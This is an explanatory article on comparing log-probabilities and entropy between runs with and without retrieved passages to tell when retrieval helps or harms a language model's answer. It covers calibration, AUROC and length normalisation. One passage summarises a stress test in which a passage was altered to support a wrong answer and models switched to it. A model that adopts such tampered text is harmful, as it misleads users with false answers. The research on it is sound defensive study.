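# Using log-probabilities and length-normalised entropy to tell when retrieval helps or harms a language model's output

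## What it means for retrieval to help or harm a token

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from a document collection to the model's prompt, alongside the user's question, so that the model can draw on them. The passages can improve an answer by supplying a fact the model lacks, but stale, false or irrelevant passages can make the model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without them. Operators want to know which has happened on a given question, usually without knowing the right answer. The model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and comparing these probabilities with and without the passages can provide a clue.

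### One model, two prompts

At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which keeps comparisons simple.

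*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) uses the example question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The right answer is Old Trafford, and a plausible wrong answer is Wembley, the national stadium in London. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after reading the question the model gives "Old" a probability of 0.70, "Wembley" 0.20, and all other tokens together 0.10. Greedy decoding picks "Old", and "Trafford" then follows with a probability of perhaps 0.98. Nearly all the uncertainty about the answer is therefore in its first token, which is one reason to look at single tokens as well as whole answers.

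RAG changes the input to this process. The basic recipe, as Jurafsky and Martin give it, is to call a retriever for the most relevant passages, build a prompt from the passages and the question, and call the model on that prompt. Write *q* for the question, *R* for the passages, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The two runs then compute:

- without retrieval: *p*(*xᵢ* | *q*, *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)
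- with retrieval: *p*(*xᵢ* | *R*, *q*, *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)

The function *p* is the same in both lines because the basic recipe involves no training and prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Only the context changes, and with it the network's intermediate values. Adding a passage stating that United have played at Old Trafford since 1910 might raise the probability of "Old" from 0.70 to 0.95. Adding instead a report of the 2024 FA Cup final, which United won at Wembley, might raise "Wembley" from 0.20 to 0.60 and make it the answer. Removing the passages returns "Old" to 0.70. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, model the distribution in the retrieval run as a fusion of one distribution that reflects the model's own knowledge and another that reflects the retrieved text.

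Since the model is fixed, any difference between the two runs comes from the prompt, though not necessarily from the passages alone. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of the effects of tampering with retrieved text, had to use a different instruction for its no-retrieval run because an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is no context.

### Four outcomes

If the right answer is known, each question falls into one of four cases.

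| Without passages | With passages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Both runs right |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Retrieval corrects an error |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Retrieval causes an error |
| Wembley | Wembley | Both runs wrong |

Xu and colleagues apply the same scheme to single tokens. They cut a sentence off partway, feed the beginning to the model with and without passages, and check which run predicts the actual next token. If only the retrieval run gets it, they count retrieval as a benefit at that token. If only the no-retrieval run gets it, they count retrieval as a harm, which they call a detriment. They don't label tokens that both runs get right or both get wrong, and exclude them from the test. This is sensible for a test of choosing between runs, since the choice makes no difference on those tokens. The omission matters more in live use, where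 both runs may be wrong. If both answer Wembley, or one answers Wembley and the other names some third ground, comparing them still selects a false answer.

In this scheme, a token is "right" if it matches the reference text, so a token can be marked wrong even when the model's answer is true. If the reference answer begins "Old Trafford" and the model begins "Manchester United play at Old Trafford", the first token counts as wrong, though the sentence contains no error. Such mismatches add noise to the labels, and they add more in long free text than in short factual answers because long text has many good ways to continue.

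Retrieval can cause more than one kind of error. *In RAG We Trust?* describes a model that correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers" when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but said it did not have enough information when given retrieved passages that missed the point. The passages led the model to replace a right answer with a refusal, which is also made of tokens and which a model can give with high confidence. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether passages could lead a model to replace a right answer with a false one. It changed one assertion in a passage to support a chosen wrong answer, and looked only at questions the model had answered correctly without passages. In one case, the right answer was Tomb Raider and the altered passage supported Uncharted. The model kept Tomb Raider when its instructions let it overrule the documents, but switched to Uncharted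 when they told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth. The fifteen systems in the study include recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the weakness is not limited to old, small models.

Overall accuracy shows only the net effect of retrieval. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval corrects 20 of its errors but makes 10 of its correct answers wrong, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. A good method of choosing between the answers with and without retrieval could recover the 10 that were lost.

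*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) uses a graded measure for answers that vary in quality. It scores each answer against the reference and defines the gain from retrieval as the logarithm of the ratio of quality with passages to quality without them, adding a tiny constant to both to avoid dividing by zero. If quality rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is ln 3, about 1.1; if it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the gain is about −1.1. A gain of zero means the two answers are of the same quality, whether good or bad.

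### Truth, grounding and confidence

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is true, whether it is grounded, and whether the model is confident in it. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not the passages are true. The model is confident in an answer if it gave the answer's tokens high probability. With a reliable collection and a good retriever, an answer will often have all three properties, but it can also have any one without the other two. Some more invented numbers illustrate this, with the model counted as confident when the first token of its answer gets a probability above 0.8.

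| Passage in the prompt | Answer | Probability | True | Grounded | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the cup final at Wembley | Old Trafford | 0.45 | yes | no | no |
| False page stating that United's home ground is Wembley | Wembley | 0.50 | no | yes | no |
| Report of the cup final at Wembley | Wembley | 0.95 | no | no | yes |

Every word of the cup final report may be true, but it is still a misleading passage if it leads the model to answer Wembley. It mentions Wembley without stating that United are based there, so it supports neither answer. Soudani and colleagues would call it independent of the answer, because a human reader could not infer from it that the answer is right (entailment) or wrong (contradiction).

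In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) distinguish truth from grounding, calling them factuality and faithfulness. They object to calling every statement that the passages do not support a hallucination, or made-up claim. On their view, a model that answers Old Trafford from memory has made no error, which seems right if the aim is correct answers. A law firm that must cite a document for every statement might reasonably care more about grounding.

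A model can be confident and wrong in ordinary use too. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a short guide for programmers, gives a model an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asks whether the article is sufficient to answer certain questions. For a question about the concepts that Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage, the model replies "True" with a probability of 99.59%, although the guide lists this question among those that the article covers only in part. Fadeeva and colleagues, citing earlier work, also note that models using RAG become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not those statements are correct. To the extent that this happens, high confidence in the retrieval run reflects the content of the passages and is a sign of correctness only if the passages are accurate.

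### The hypothesis

The main reason to use the model's probabilities is that little else is available when a real user asks a question. The four outcomes and the gain of Dado and colleagues both need a reference answer, and there isn't one at run time. But a programmer can request the log-probability of each generated token along with the text, as the OpenAI guide describes. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so 0.95 becomes −0.05 and 0.20 becomes −1.61. Zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less confidence. The main added computation is the second run. Xu and colleagues count two generations for a comparison of this kind, against ten for methods that sample many answers and check whether they agree.

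The hypothesis to be tested is that the more confident run is more reliable. Xu and colleagues apply this to individual tokens. They compare the top token's log-probability, or an entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), between the runs with and without retrieval, and treat retrieval as helpful where its run is more confident. Dado and colleagues assume that the more retrieval reduces the model's uncertainty, the more it improves the answer. Soudani and colleagues state as a lemma that if one response is false and the other true, the false one should have higher uncertainty.

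A user needs to infer truth from confidence, which is the converse of what the lemma states. This inference is valid when exactly one of the two answers is true, because the answer with higher confidence must then be the true one. The lemma does not apply when both answers are false.

On the stadium question, whether the rule keeps the right answer depends on how confident the model becomes in the wrong one after reading misleading passages. Suppose the model alone answers Old Trafford with a first-token probability of 0.70, a log-probability of −0.36, and the passages change its answer to Wembley. If Wembley's probability is 0.50 (−0.69), the no-retrieval run scores higher and the rule keeps Old Trafford, the right answer. If it is 0.90 (−0.11), the rule picks Wembley instead. Which case is more common, and with which models and passages, is an empirical question.

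### AUROC and calibration

Researchers need a measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad ones. The usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

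When comparing runs with and without retrieved passages, AUROC can measure how well a score separates tokens where retrieval helped from tokens where it harmed. The score can be the token's log-probability with passages minus its log-probability without them. Suppose retrieval helped on three tokens, with scores of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.1, and harmed on two, with scores of 0.3 and −0.8. The helped token has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one helped and one harmed token (the exception is −0.1 against 0.3), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

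AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off, so an AUROC of 83% does not mean that 83% of decisions are right. Trusting retrieval whenever the score is above zero gives the wrong decision for the tokens at −0.1 and 0.3, so it gets three of five right. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 would get four right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are right. Expected calibration error, the common summary figure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and ten a confidence of 0.6, and six in each group are right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error over all twenty is 0.15.

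*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two-prediction examples to show that a score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that gives every answer 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A model that gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95 has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is far too confident. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for comparing different confidence signals, because calibration measures need scores that can be read as probabilities, and many signals don't provide them.

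Calibration still matters when comparing confidence between runs. Suppose the model's confidence without passages is 0.70 for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones, and that adding passages raises these to 0.95 and 0.80. Within each run, right answers always rank above wrong ones. But if retrieval replaces the correct answer, Old Trafford, at 0.70 with Wembley at 0.80, choosing the more confident answer selects the wrong one. With these numbers, that rule always chooses the answer produced with retrieval. A user could fix this by accepting a changed answer only when retrieval raises confidence by at least, say, 0.3, since a correction raises it by 0.55 and a new error by only 0.10. Finding that margin requires a set of questions with known answers.

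## Computing log-probabilities and length-normalised entropy

To compare two runs, a user has to reduce each run's probabilities to a number. The usual scores describe one token, one answer, or the whole range of answers the model might have given. The choice matters because two scores can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders.

In the formulas below, the answer *x*₁ … *x*_L has *L* tokens. *pᵢ*(*v*) is the probability of the vocabulary token *v* at position *i*, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

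### Scores for one token

The log-probability of a generated token is

*ℓᵢ* = ln *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*)

and depends only on the probability of that token. Token entropy takes in the whole vocabulary:

*Hᵢ* = −Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*) ln *pᵢ*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) lists a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which gives a maximum entropy of 11.8 nats. The unit is nats because the logarithm is natural. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

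In the stadium question, "Old" had probability 0.70 and "Wembley" 0.20. We assume the remaining 0.10 goes to "The", which would begin "The Theatre of Dreams", Old Trafford's nickname. The log-probability of "Old" is −0.36. The entropy at that position is the sum of one term for each token, 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. At the next position, "Trafford" has probability 0.98 and some other token 0.02, so the log-probability of "Trafford" is −0.02 and the entropy is 0.10 nats.

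Here both scores show more doubt about the first token than the second. They need not agree:

| Distribution | Top token | Other tokens | Log-probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | one at 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.7 | thirty at 0.01 each | −0.36 | 1.63 |

B is more confident by log-probability but less confident by entropy. The top token's log-probability doesn't depend on how the remaining 0.3 of probability is divided, but entropy rises as that probability is spread over more tokens. If one other token had all of it, B's entropy would be only 0.61. Spreading it evenly over thirty tokens adds 0.3 × ln 30, or 1.02.

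Neither score distinguishes doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording, so which one is the better guide depends on what the other tokens mean. In A, the two candidates might be "Old" and "Wembley", which would be real doubt about the fact. In B, the thirty low-probability candidates might be thirty football grounds, or thirty ways to start a sentence that ends in Old Trafford.

The scores also differ in that only the log-probability depends on which token the system picks, since entropy is a property of the whole distribution. With random sampling from A, the log-probability of the generated token is −0.51 with probability 0.6 and −0.92 with probability 0.4.

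### Scores for one answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs:

ln *P*(*x*) = Σᵢ *ℓᵢ*

For "Old Trafford" this is −0.36 − 0.02 = −0.38, a probability of 0.69. Since no log-probability is above zero, each extra token can only lower the sum, and long answers score badly just for being long. The usual remedy is the mean log-probability:

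(1/*L*) Σᵢ *ℓᵢ*

This gives a mean log-probability of −0.19 for "Old Trafford". Raising *e* to that power gives 0.83, the geometric mean of the two token probabilities. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the negated mean, here 1.21. It contains the same information, but a lower value means more confidence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark that the mean log-probability has had empirical success but so far has little theoretical justification. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the automatic growth with length, but not every effect of length.

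Mean token entropy averages the other token score in the same way:

(1/*L*) Σᵢ *Hᵢ*

For "Old Trafford" it is (0.80 + 0.10)/2 = 0.45 nats. Both averages need only one generated answer per run. The end of an answer normally has its own token, which a user must count in both runs or in neither.

### Entropy over all possible answers

A mean along one answer leaves out the answers the model might have given instead. Predictive entropy includes them:

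*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) ln *P*(*y*), summed over all possible answers *y*

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 131,072 there are about 4 × 10²⁵ answers of five tokens, and the model would have to score each one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, who worked on machine translation and speech recognition, estimate it from *S* answers sampled from the model. Without length normalisation, the estimate is the average of the negative log-probabilities:

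−(1/*S*) Σₛ ln *P*(*y*ₛ)

Distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so Malinin and Gales divide each log-probability by the length *L*ₛ of its answer. They call the result a "rate", meaning entropy per token:

−(1/*S*) Σₛ (1/*L*ₛ) ln *P*(*y*ₛ)

This is length-normalised entropy in its original sense. Suppose ten samples on the stadium question come out as follows and, for simplicity, that "The" always leads to the full nickname.

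| Answer | Times drawn | Tokens | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | 7 | 2 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Wembley | 2 | 1 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| The Theatre of Dreams | 1 | 4 | −2.30 | −0.58 |

The unnormalised estimate is 0.82 nats, while the true value in this small example is 0.87. The estimate differs because the ten draws missed the rare answers in which something other than "Trafford" follows "Old". The normalised estimate is 0.51 nats per token. Dividing by length cuts the nickname's contribution to a quarter and leaves Wembley's unchanged.

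Malinin and Gales also give a second estimator, which replaces the log-probability of each sampled token with the full token entropy at that position:

(1/*S*) Σₛ (1/*L*ₛ) Σᵢ *Hᵢ*

This is mean token entropy, averaged over the sampled answers. Malinin and Gales expect it to be more stable with few samples because it uses the whole distribution at every step, while the first estimator uses only the sampled tokens. For a one-token answer drawn from distribution A, the first estimator gives 0.51 or 0.92 per sample, and its average approaches the true value of 0.67 only as samples accumulate. The second gives 0.67 from any one sample. Malinin and Gales describe the two estimators as identical in the limit of many samples. This holds for plain sums, but it can fail when each answer is divided by its own length and lengths vary. On the stadium question, the normalised versions converge to 0.54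 and 0.50.

For a one-token answer, *L* is 1, so length normalisation has no effect. Mean log-probability equals log-probability, and length-normalised entropy, mean token entropy and predictive entropy all equal token entropy (apart from sampling error). A token-by-token comparison that lists "length-normalised entropy" among its scores is therefore using token entropy.

Malinin and Gales compute *P* by averaging an ensemble of separately trained models. They use the disagreement between the models to separate uncertainty in the task, such as when a sentence has several good translations, from uncertainty due to the models' lack of knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues use one model, as most users must, because training several large models is often too expensive. A single model's entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, which makes it less useful for judging retrieval, because retrieved passages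 can supply missing facts.

In the stadium example, "Old Trafford" and "The Theatre of Dreams" also count as different answers, though they name the same ground. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, corrects this by adding the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. In their example, the model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The ordinary entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. To decide which answers match, Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller language model to check whether each implies the other.

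### One name for several quantities

Papers use "length-normalised entropy", or a similar name, for different calculations. The table lists these calculations and their values for the stadium question.

| What the formula averages | Answers used | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln *P*(*y*)/*L* | ten samples | length-normalised entropy | 0.51 |
| −ln *P*(*y*)/*L* | "Old Trafford" only | mean log-probability, sign reversed | 0.19 |
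| −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*) at each position | "Old Trafford" only | mean token entropy | 0.45 |
| *p* ln *p* of each generated token | ten samples | neither an entropy nor a log-probability | −0.16 |

The last row is the formula that Wagle, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) call "normalized predictive entropy" in *Empirical Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science*. It has no minus sign and no sum over the vocabulary. The sign is easy to fix, but the missing sum is more serious, because *p* ln *p* for a single token is close to zero both when *p* is near 1 and when it is near 0. With the sign corrected, a token with probability 0.90 contributes 0.09 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 0.05, so the much less likely token gets the lower entropy. Wagle and colleagues report that their retrieval-augmented models were more confident when wrong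 than when right. For this score, that result is hard to interpret without knowing whether their code follows the printed formula. They also used semantic entropy, which they print with the usual sign.

Readers can identify which quantity a paper uses by checking whether the formula sums over the vocabulary and how many answers per question enter the average. They also need to check the sign and the base of the logarithm before comparing numbers between papers. If the text gives no formula, the code is the only safe guide.

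### Samples and temperature

Greedy decoding is enough to compute mean log-probability and mean token entropy, but it can't be used to estimate predictive entropy. It produces the same answer every time, so averaging over ten greedy answers gives only that one answer's negative log-probability.

Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends each. It returns each answer once, however likely, so Malinin and Gales correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability. On the stadium question, the three answers in the table of samples give a normalised entropy of 0.52 with those weights and 0.79 with equal weights. Wagle and colleagues generated five answers by beam search, and the average printed in their paper weights them equally.

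The number of samples needed depends on the use. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question and found that fewer than twenty are often sufficient. But they were ranking thousands of questions, where errors on single questions partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when an operator is deciding about one question. An estimate of distribution B's entropy from ten sampled tokens has a standard error of about 0.6 nats, because each rare token adds 4.6 to the sum and each common one only 0.36. A gap of 0.3 nats between two ten-sample estimates could therefore easily be noise. A hundred samples reduce the standard error to 0.2. Token entropy computed directly from the probabilities has no sampling error at a given position.

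The system divides the logits by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At *T* = 0.5, A's probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, with an entropy of 0.62. B's top token rises to 0.994 and its entropy drops to 0.06. B was more uncertain than A at *T* = 1 but is now much less uncertain. Both runs must therefore use the same temperature, and any report of the result should state it.

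Lowering the sampling temperature makes samples more accurate but less varied. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the highest AUROC for both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. Earlier work had used 1.0.

According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities computed at *T* = 1 whatever temperature the user sets for sampling. If a user samples from B at 0.5, the negative of the average returned log-probability tends towards 0.38, which matches B's entropy at neither *T* = 1 (1.63) nor *T* = 0.5 (0.06). Computing token entropies from the returned values avoids this mismatch at any given position, though the sampling temperature still affects which answers the system generates. When Moslonka and colleagues lowered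 the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 for one model, AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

### Estimating entropy from the top few tokens

Computing token entropy requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but commercial interfaces return at most a short list. Moslonka and colleagues therefore sum −*p* log₂ *p* over only the *K* most probable tokens at each position, then average these sums over the answer. The result, which they call the Entropy Production Rate (EPR), is the mean token entropy in bits without the contribution of less probable tokens.

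The size of the missing part has an upper limit. Let *Q* be the probability left over after the top *K* tokens, and let *M* be the number of other tokens that the sampler could still choose. The missing entropy is greatest when those *M* tokens share *Q* equally, which gives, in nats,

*Q* (ln *M* − ln *Q*)

Moslonka and colleagues restricted sampling to the top 50 tokens, so *M* is 40 when *K* is 10. Across 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median *Q* fell below 0.0001 by *K* = 10. When *Q* is 0.0001, the missing entropy is at most 0.0013 nats, which is negligible.

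However, the median describes a typical token, and most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict. The uncertain tokens matter more here, and their distributions can have long tails. Truncation can then reverse the order of two distributions. Over the top ten tokens, distribution B has an entropy of 0.66 nats, just below A's 0.67, but B's full entropy is 1.63 and A's is still 0.67. A simple check is to compute *Q*, which is 0.21 for B. Treating the remainder as one extra token gives B a lower limit of 0.99, which is enough to put it above A. The formula above, with *M* = 40, gives an upper limit of 1.77.

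This loss seems to have mattered little in the experiments. Moslonka and colleagues tested four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using one sampled answer per question and *K* = 15. An AI judge marked the TriviaQA answers right or wrong, and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 cases. The researchers also trained a weighted version, WEPR, which learns from labelled TriviaQA answers how much the token at each rank should count. WEPR uses the highest value along the answer as well as the average. For comparison, they ran SelfCheckGPT, which measures how closely ten sampled answers agree. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models.

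| Task | EPR | WEPR | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Wrong answers, WebQuestions | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Answers given without the relevant pages | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.64–0.80 |

On most models, a single answer with a short list of probabilities did about as well as ten answers, or better. In a separate test with one model, AUROC levelled off at a *K* of about 8 to 10. The drop on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, shows that figures from one dataset may not hold on another.

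The last row is the closest to a comparison with and without retrieval. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about one 81-page financial report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. Entropy separated the two conditions fairly well, which suggests that it rises when the needed evidence is missing. But the test used only one document and supplied only relevant pages, so it doesn't show how entropy responds to misleading passages. They also warn of false alarms when a model is uncertain about wording, particularly at the start of an answer, and they tested only short answers.

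### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Log-probabilities have become harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, still describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A single request can also return up to 128 sampled answers. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers should remove the log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort, the amount of thinking before the answer, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Where log-probabilities remain available, they describe a model answering without reasoning first, which may not be how the operator means to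 use it.

Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. Its post *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* presented them as a feature for developers in July 2025. By April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting errors from requests that used to work. In August a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a user in the earlier thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Google Cloud's reference page listed the request fields in March 2026 without saying which models support them, so a test call is a better way than the documentation to find out whether a model returns log-probabilities.

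Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The layer's log-probability field is always empty, according to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's page on it, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

Open-weight models avoid these restrictions because users can download the weights and compute the full distribution at every position. Moslonka and colleagues ran their open-weight models through vLLM. The scores describe the open model's confidence, so they can't be used as a measure of a commercial model's confidence on the same question.

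If an interface returns only text, a user can still sample several answers and count their distinct meanings. Kuhn and colleagues found that, for their largest model (30 billion parameters), this count had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph as it would in RAG, the count had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

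## What dividing by length corrects and what it distorts

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens makes short and long answers comparable, but whether the comparison is fair depends on how uncertainty grows with length. If every token has a log-probability of −0.05, the total is −0.10 for two tokens and −1.00 for twenty, so the probability of the whole answer drops from 0.90 to 0.37 even though the model's confidence in each token is the same.

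Dividing by length gives −0.05 in both cases, as intended. Without it, a wrong one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 (−0.69) would score higher than a correct twenty-token answer at −1.00. According to Kuhn and colleagues, dividing by length amounts to assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They consider this roughly true in some settings but not in others, such as when the aim is to match a short reference answer and longer answers are usually more uncertain. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where they are single words or very short phrases.

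A simple model shows when the assumption fails. Suppose an answer's negative log-probability is a fixed amount *F* for the fact it states plus a small amount *b* for each of its *L* tokens:

- total: *F* + *bL*
- mean: *b* + *F*/*L*

Suppose an answer's total uncertainty is *F* + *bn*, where *F* is the doubt about the fact, *b* is the amount each token adds, and *n* is the number of tokens. As the answer gets longer, the total rises and the mean per token falls, although *F* stays the same. With *F* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, going from 2 tokens to 20 raises the total from 1.1 to 2.0 and lowers the mean from 0.55 to 0.10. Dividing by length removes its effect completely only if *F* is zero. *F* is likely to be large in a factual answer, where most of the doubt is often about one name.

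### Passages change the length of the answer

Dividing by length matters mainly when the two runs give answers of different lengths. A model that answers "Old Trafford" from memory may write a sentence about how long United have played there when its prompt includes a passage. A clear passage can also shorten the answer. *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that when the retrieved text gives enough support, the model often states the answer at the start, and that correct answers on TriviaQA typically came in shorter outputs.

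The quality of the added text also seems to affect response length. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a model that reasoned before answering wrote its shortest responses when the prompt contained helpful information and its longest when the information was misleading. The paper suggests that the model writes more when it tries to reconcile conflicting cues. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions: reasoning was 23% shorter when retrieval resolved the question early and 8% longer when retrieval failed. The form of the evidence can have a larger effect. For one group of participants in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026), the model's median answer was 92 words when it worked from a person's whole record and 144 words when it worked from a written memory.

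These figures offer only indirect support because they cover reasoning as well as answers and compare different kinds of evidence. Direct measurements of answer length with and without passages seem scarce, so anyone running the comparison should record both lengths.

If final answers follow the pattern in *Thinking in a Crowd*, helpful passages shorten the answer and misleading ones lengthen it. Shorter answers have higher mean uncertainty, so the mean would be biased against helpful passages. Total uncertainty, which isn't divided by length, would favour the run with helpful passages, partly just because its answer is shorter.

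### One wrong name among easy words

Suppose the retrieval run gives a 20-token answer that is wrong because it contains the wrong name. The name is one token with a log-probability of −2.30 (a probability of 0.10), and the other 19 tokens have log-probabilities of −0.05 each. The total is −3.25 and the mean is −0.16. The no-retrieval run gives a correct one-token answer with a probability of 0.8, so its total and mean are both −0.22.

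The wrong answer looks more certain by its mean log-probability, although the model gave the wrong name only a one in ten chance, because the average includes 19 easy tokens. The order flips when the wrong answer is about 13 tokens long, since its mean would be −0.24 with 12 tokens and −0.21 with 14. Mean token entropy has the same weakness, since it also averages one uncertain position with many easy ones.

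### Length effects that remain after division

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how far uncertainty scores depend on length in real outputs. It used 2,000 random items from each of eight translation datasets, the summarisation dataset XSum and the school arithmetic dataset GSM8K. For every score, it fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length. The table gives the slopes for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A positive slope means that longer outputs look more uncertain.

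| Uncertainty score | German–English translation (WMT14) | Summarisation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability, total | +0.445 | +0.142 | +0.418 |
| Negative log-probability, mean | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Length-normalised entropy, sampled | −0.006 | −0.026 | +0.096 |

The total rises with length and the two single-answer means fall, as the simple model predicts. Length-normalised entropy depends less on length, and its slopes for translation and summarisation in the table are not statistically significant. Across 24 pairs of translation dataset and model, however, it fell with length in fourteen and had no significant trend in ten.

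Mean log-probability and mean token entropy indicate more confidence in longer outputs. In arithmetic this is misleading, since accuracy fell with length for both models tested, probably because harder problems need longer solutions. In summarisation, quality rose slightly with length, so some of the extra confidence may be justified.

Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as unrelated to length. In their appendix, however, 45 of 72 trends in quality with length are significant at the 5% level. Most of these trends are small, and some are positive while others are negative.

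### Correcting for length by regression

Vashurin and colleagues propose to estimate the length effect and subtract it. The basic version needs no correct answers:

1. Collect a set of outputs and record each one's length |*y*| and uncertainty score *u*.
2. Fit a straight line, *û* = *α*|*y*| + *β*, by least squares.
3. For each new output, compute *u* − *û*, the amount by which it is more uncertain than is usual for its length.

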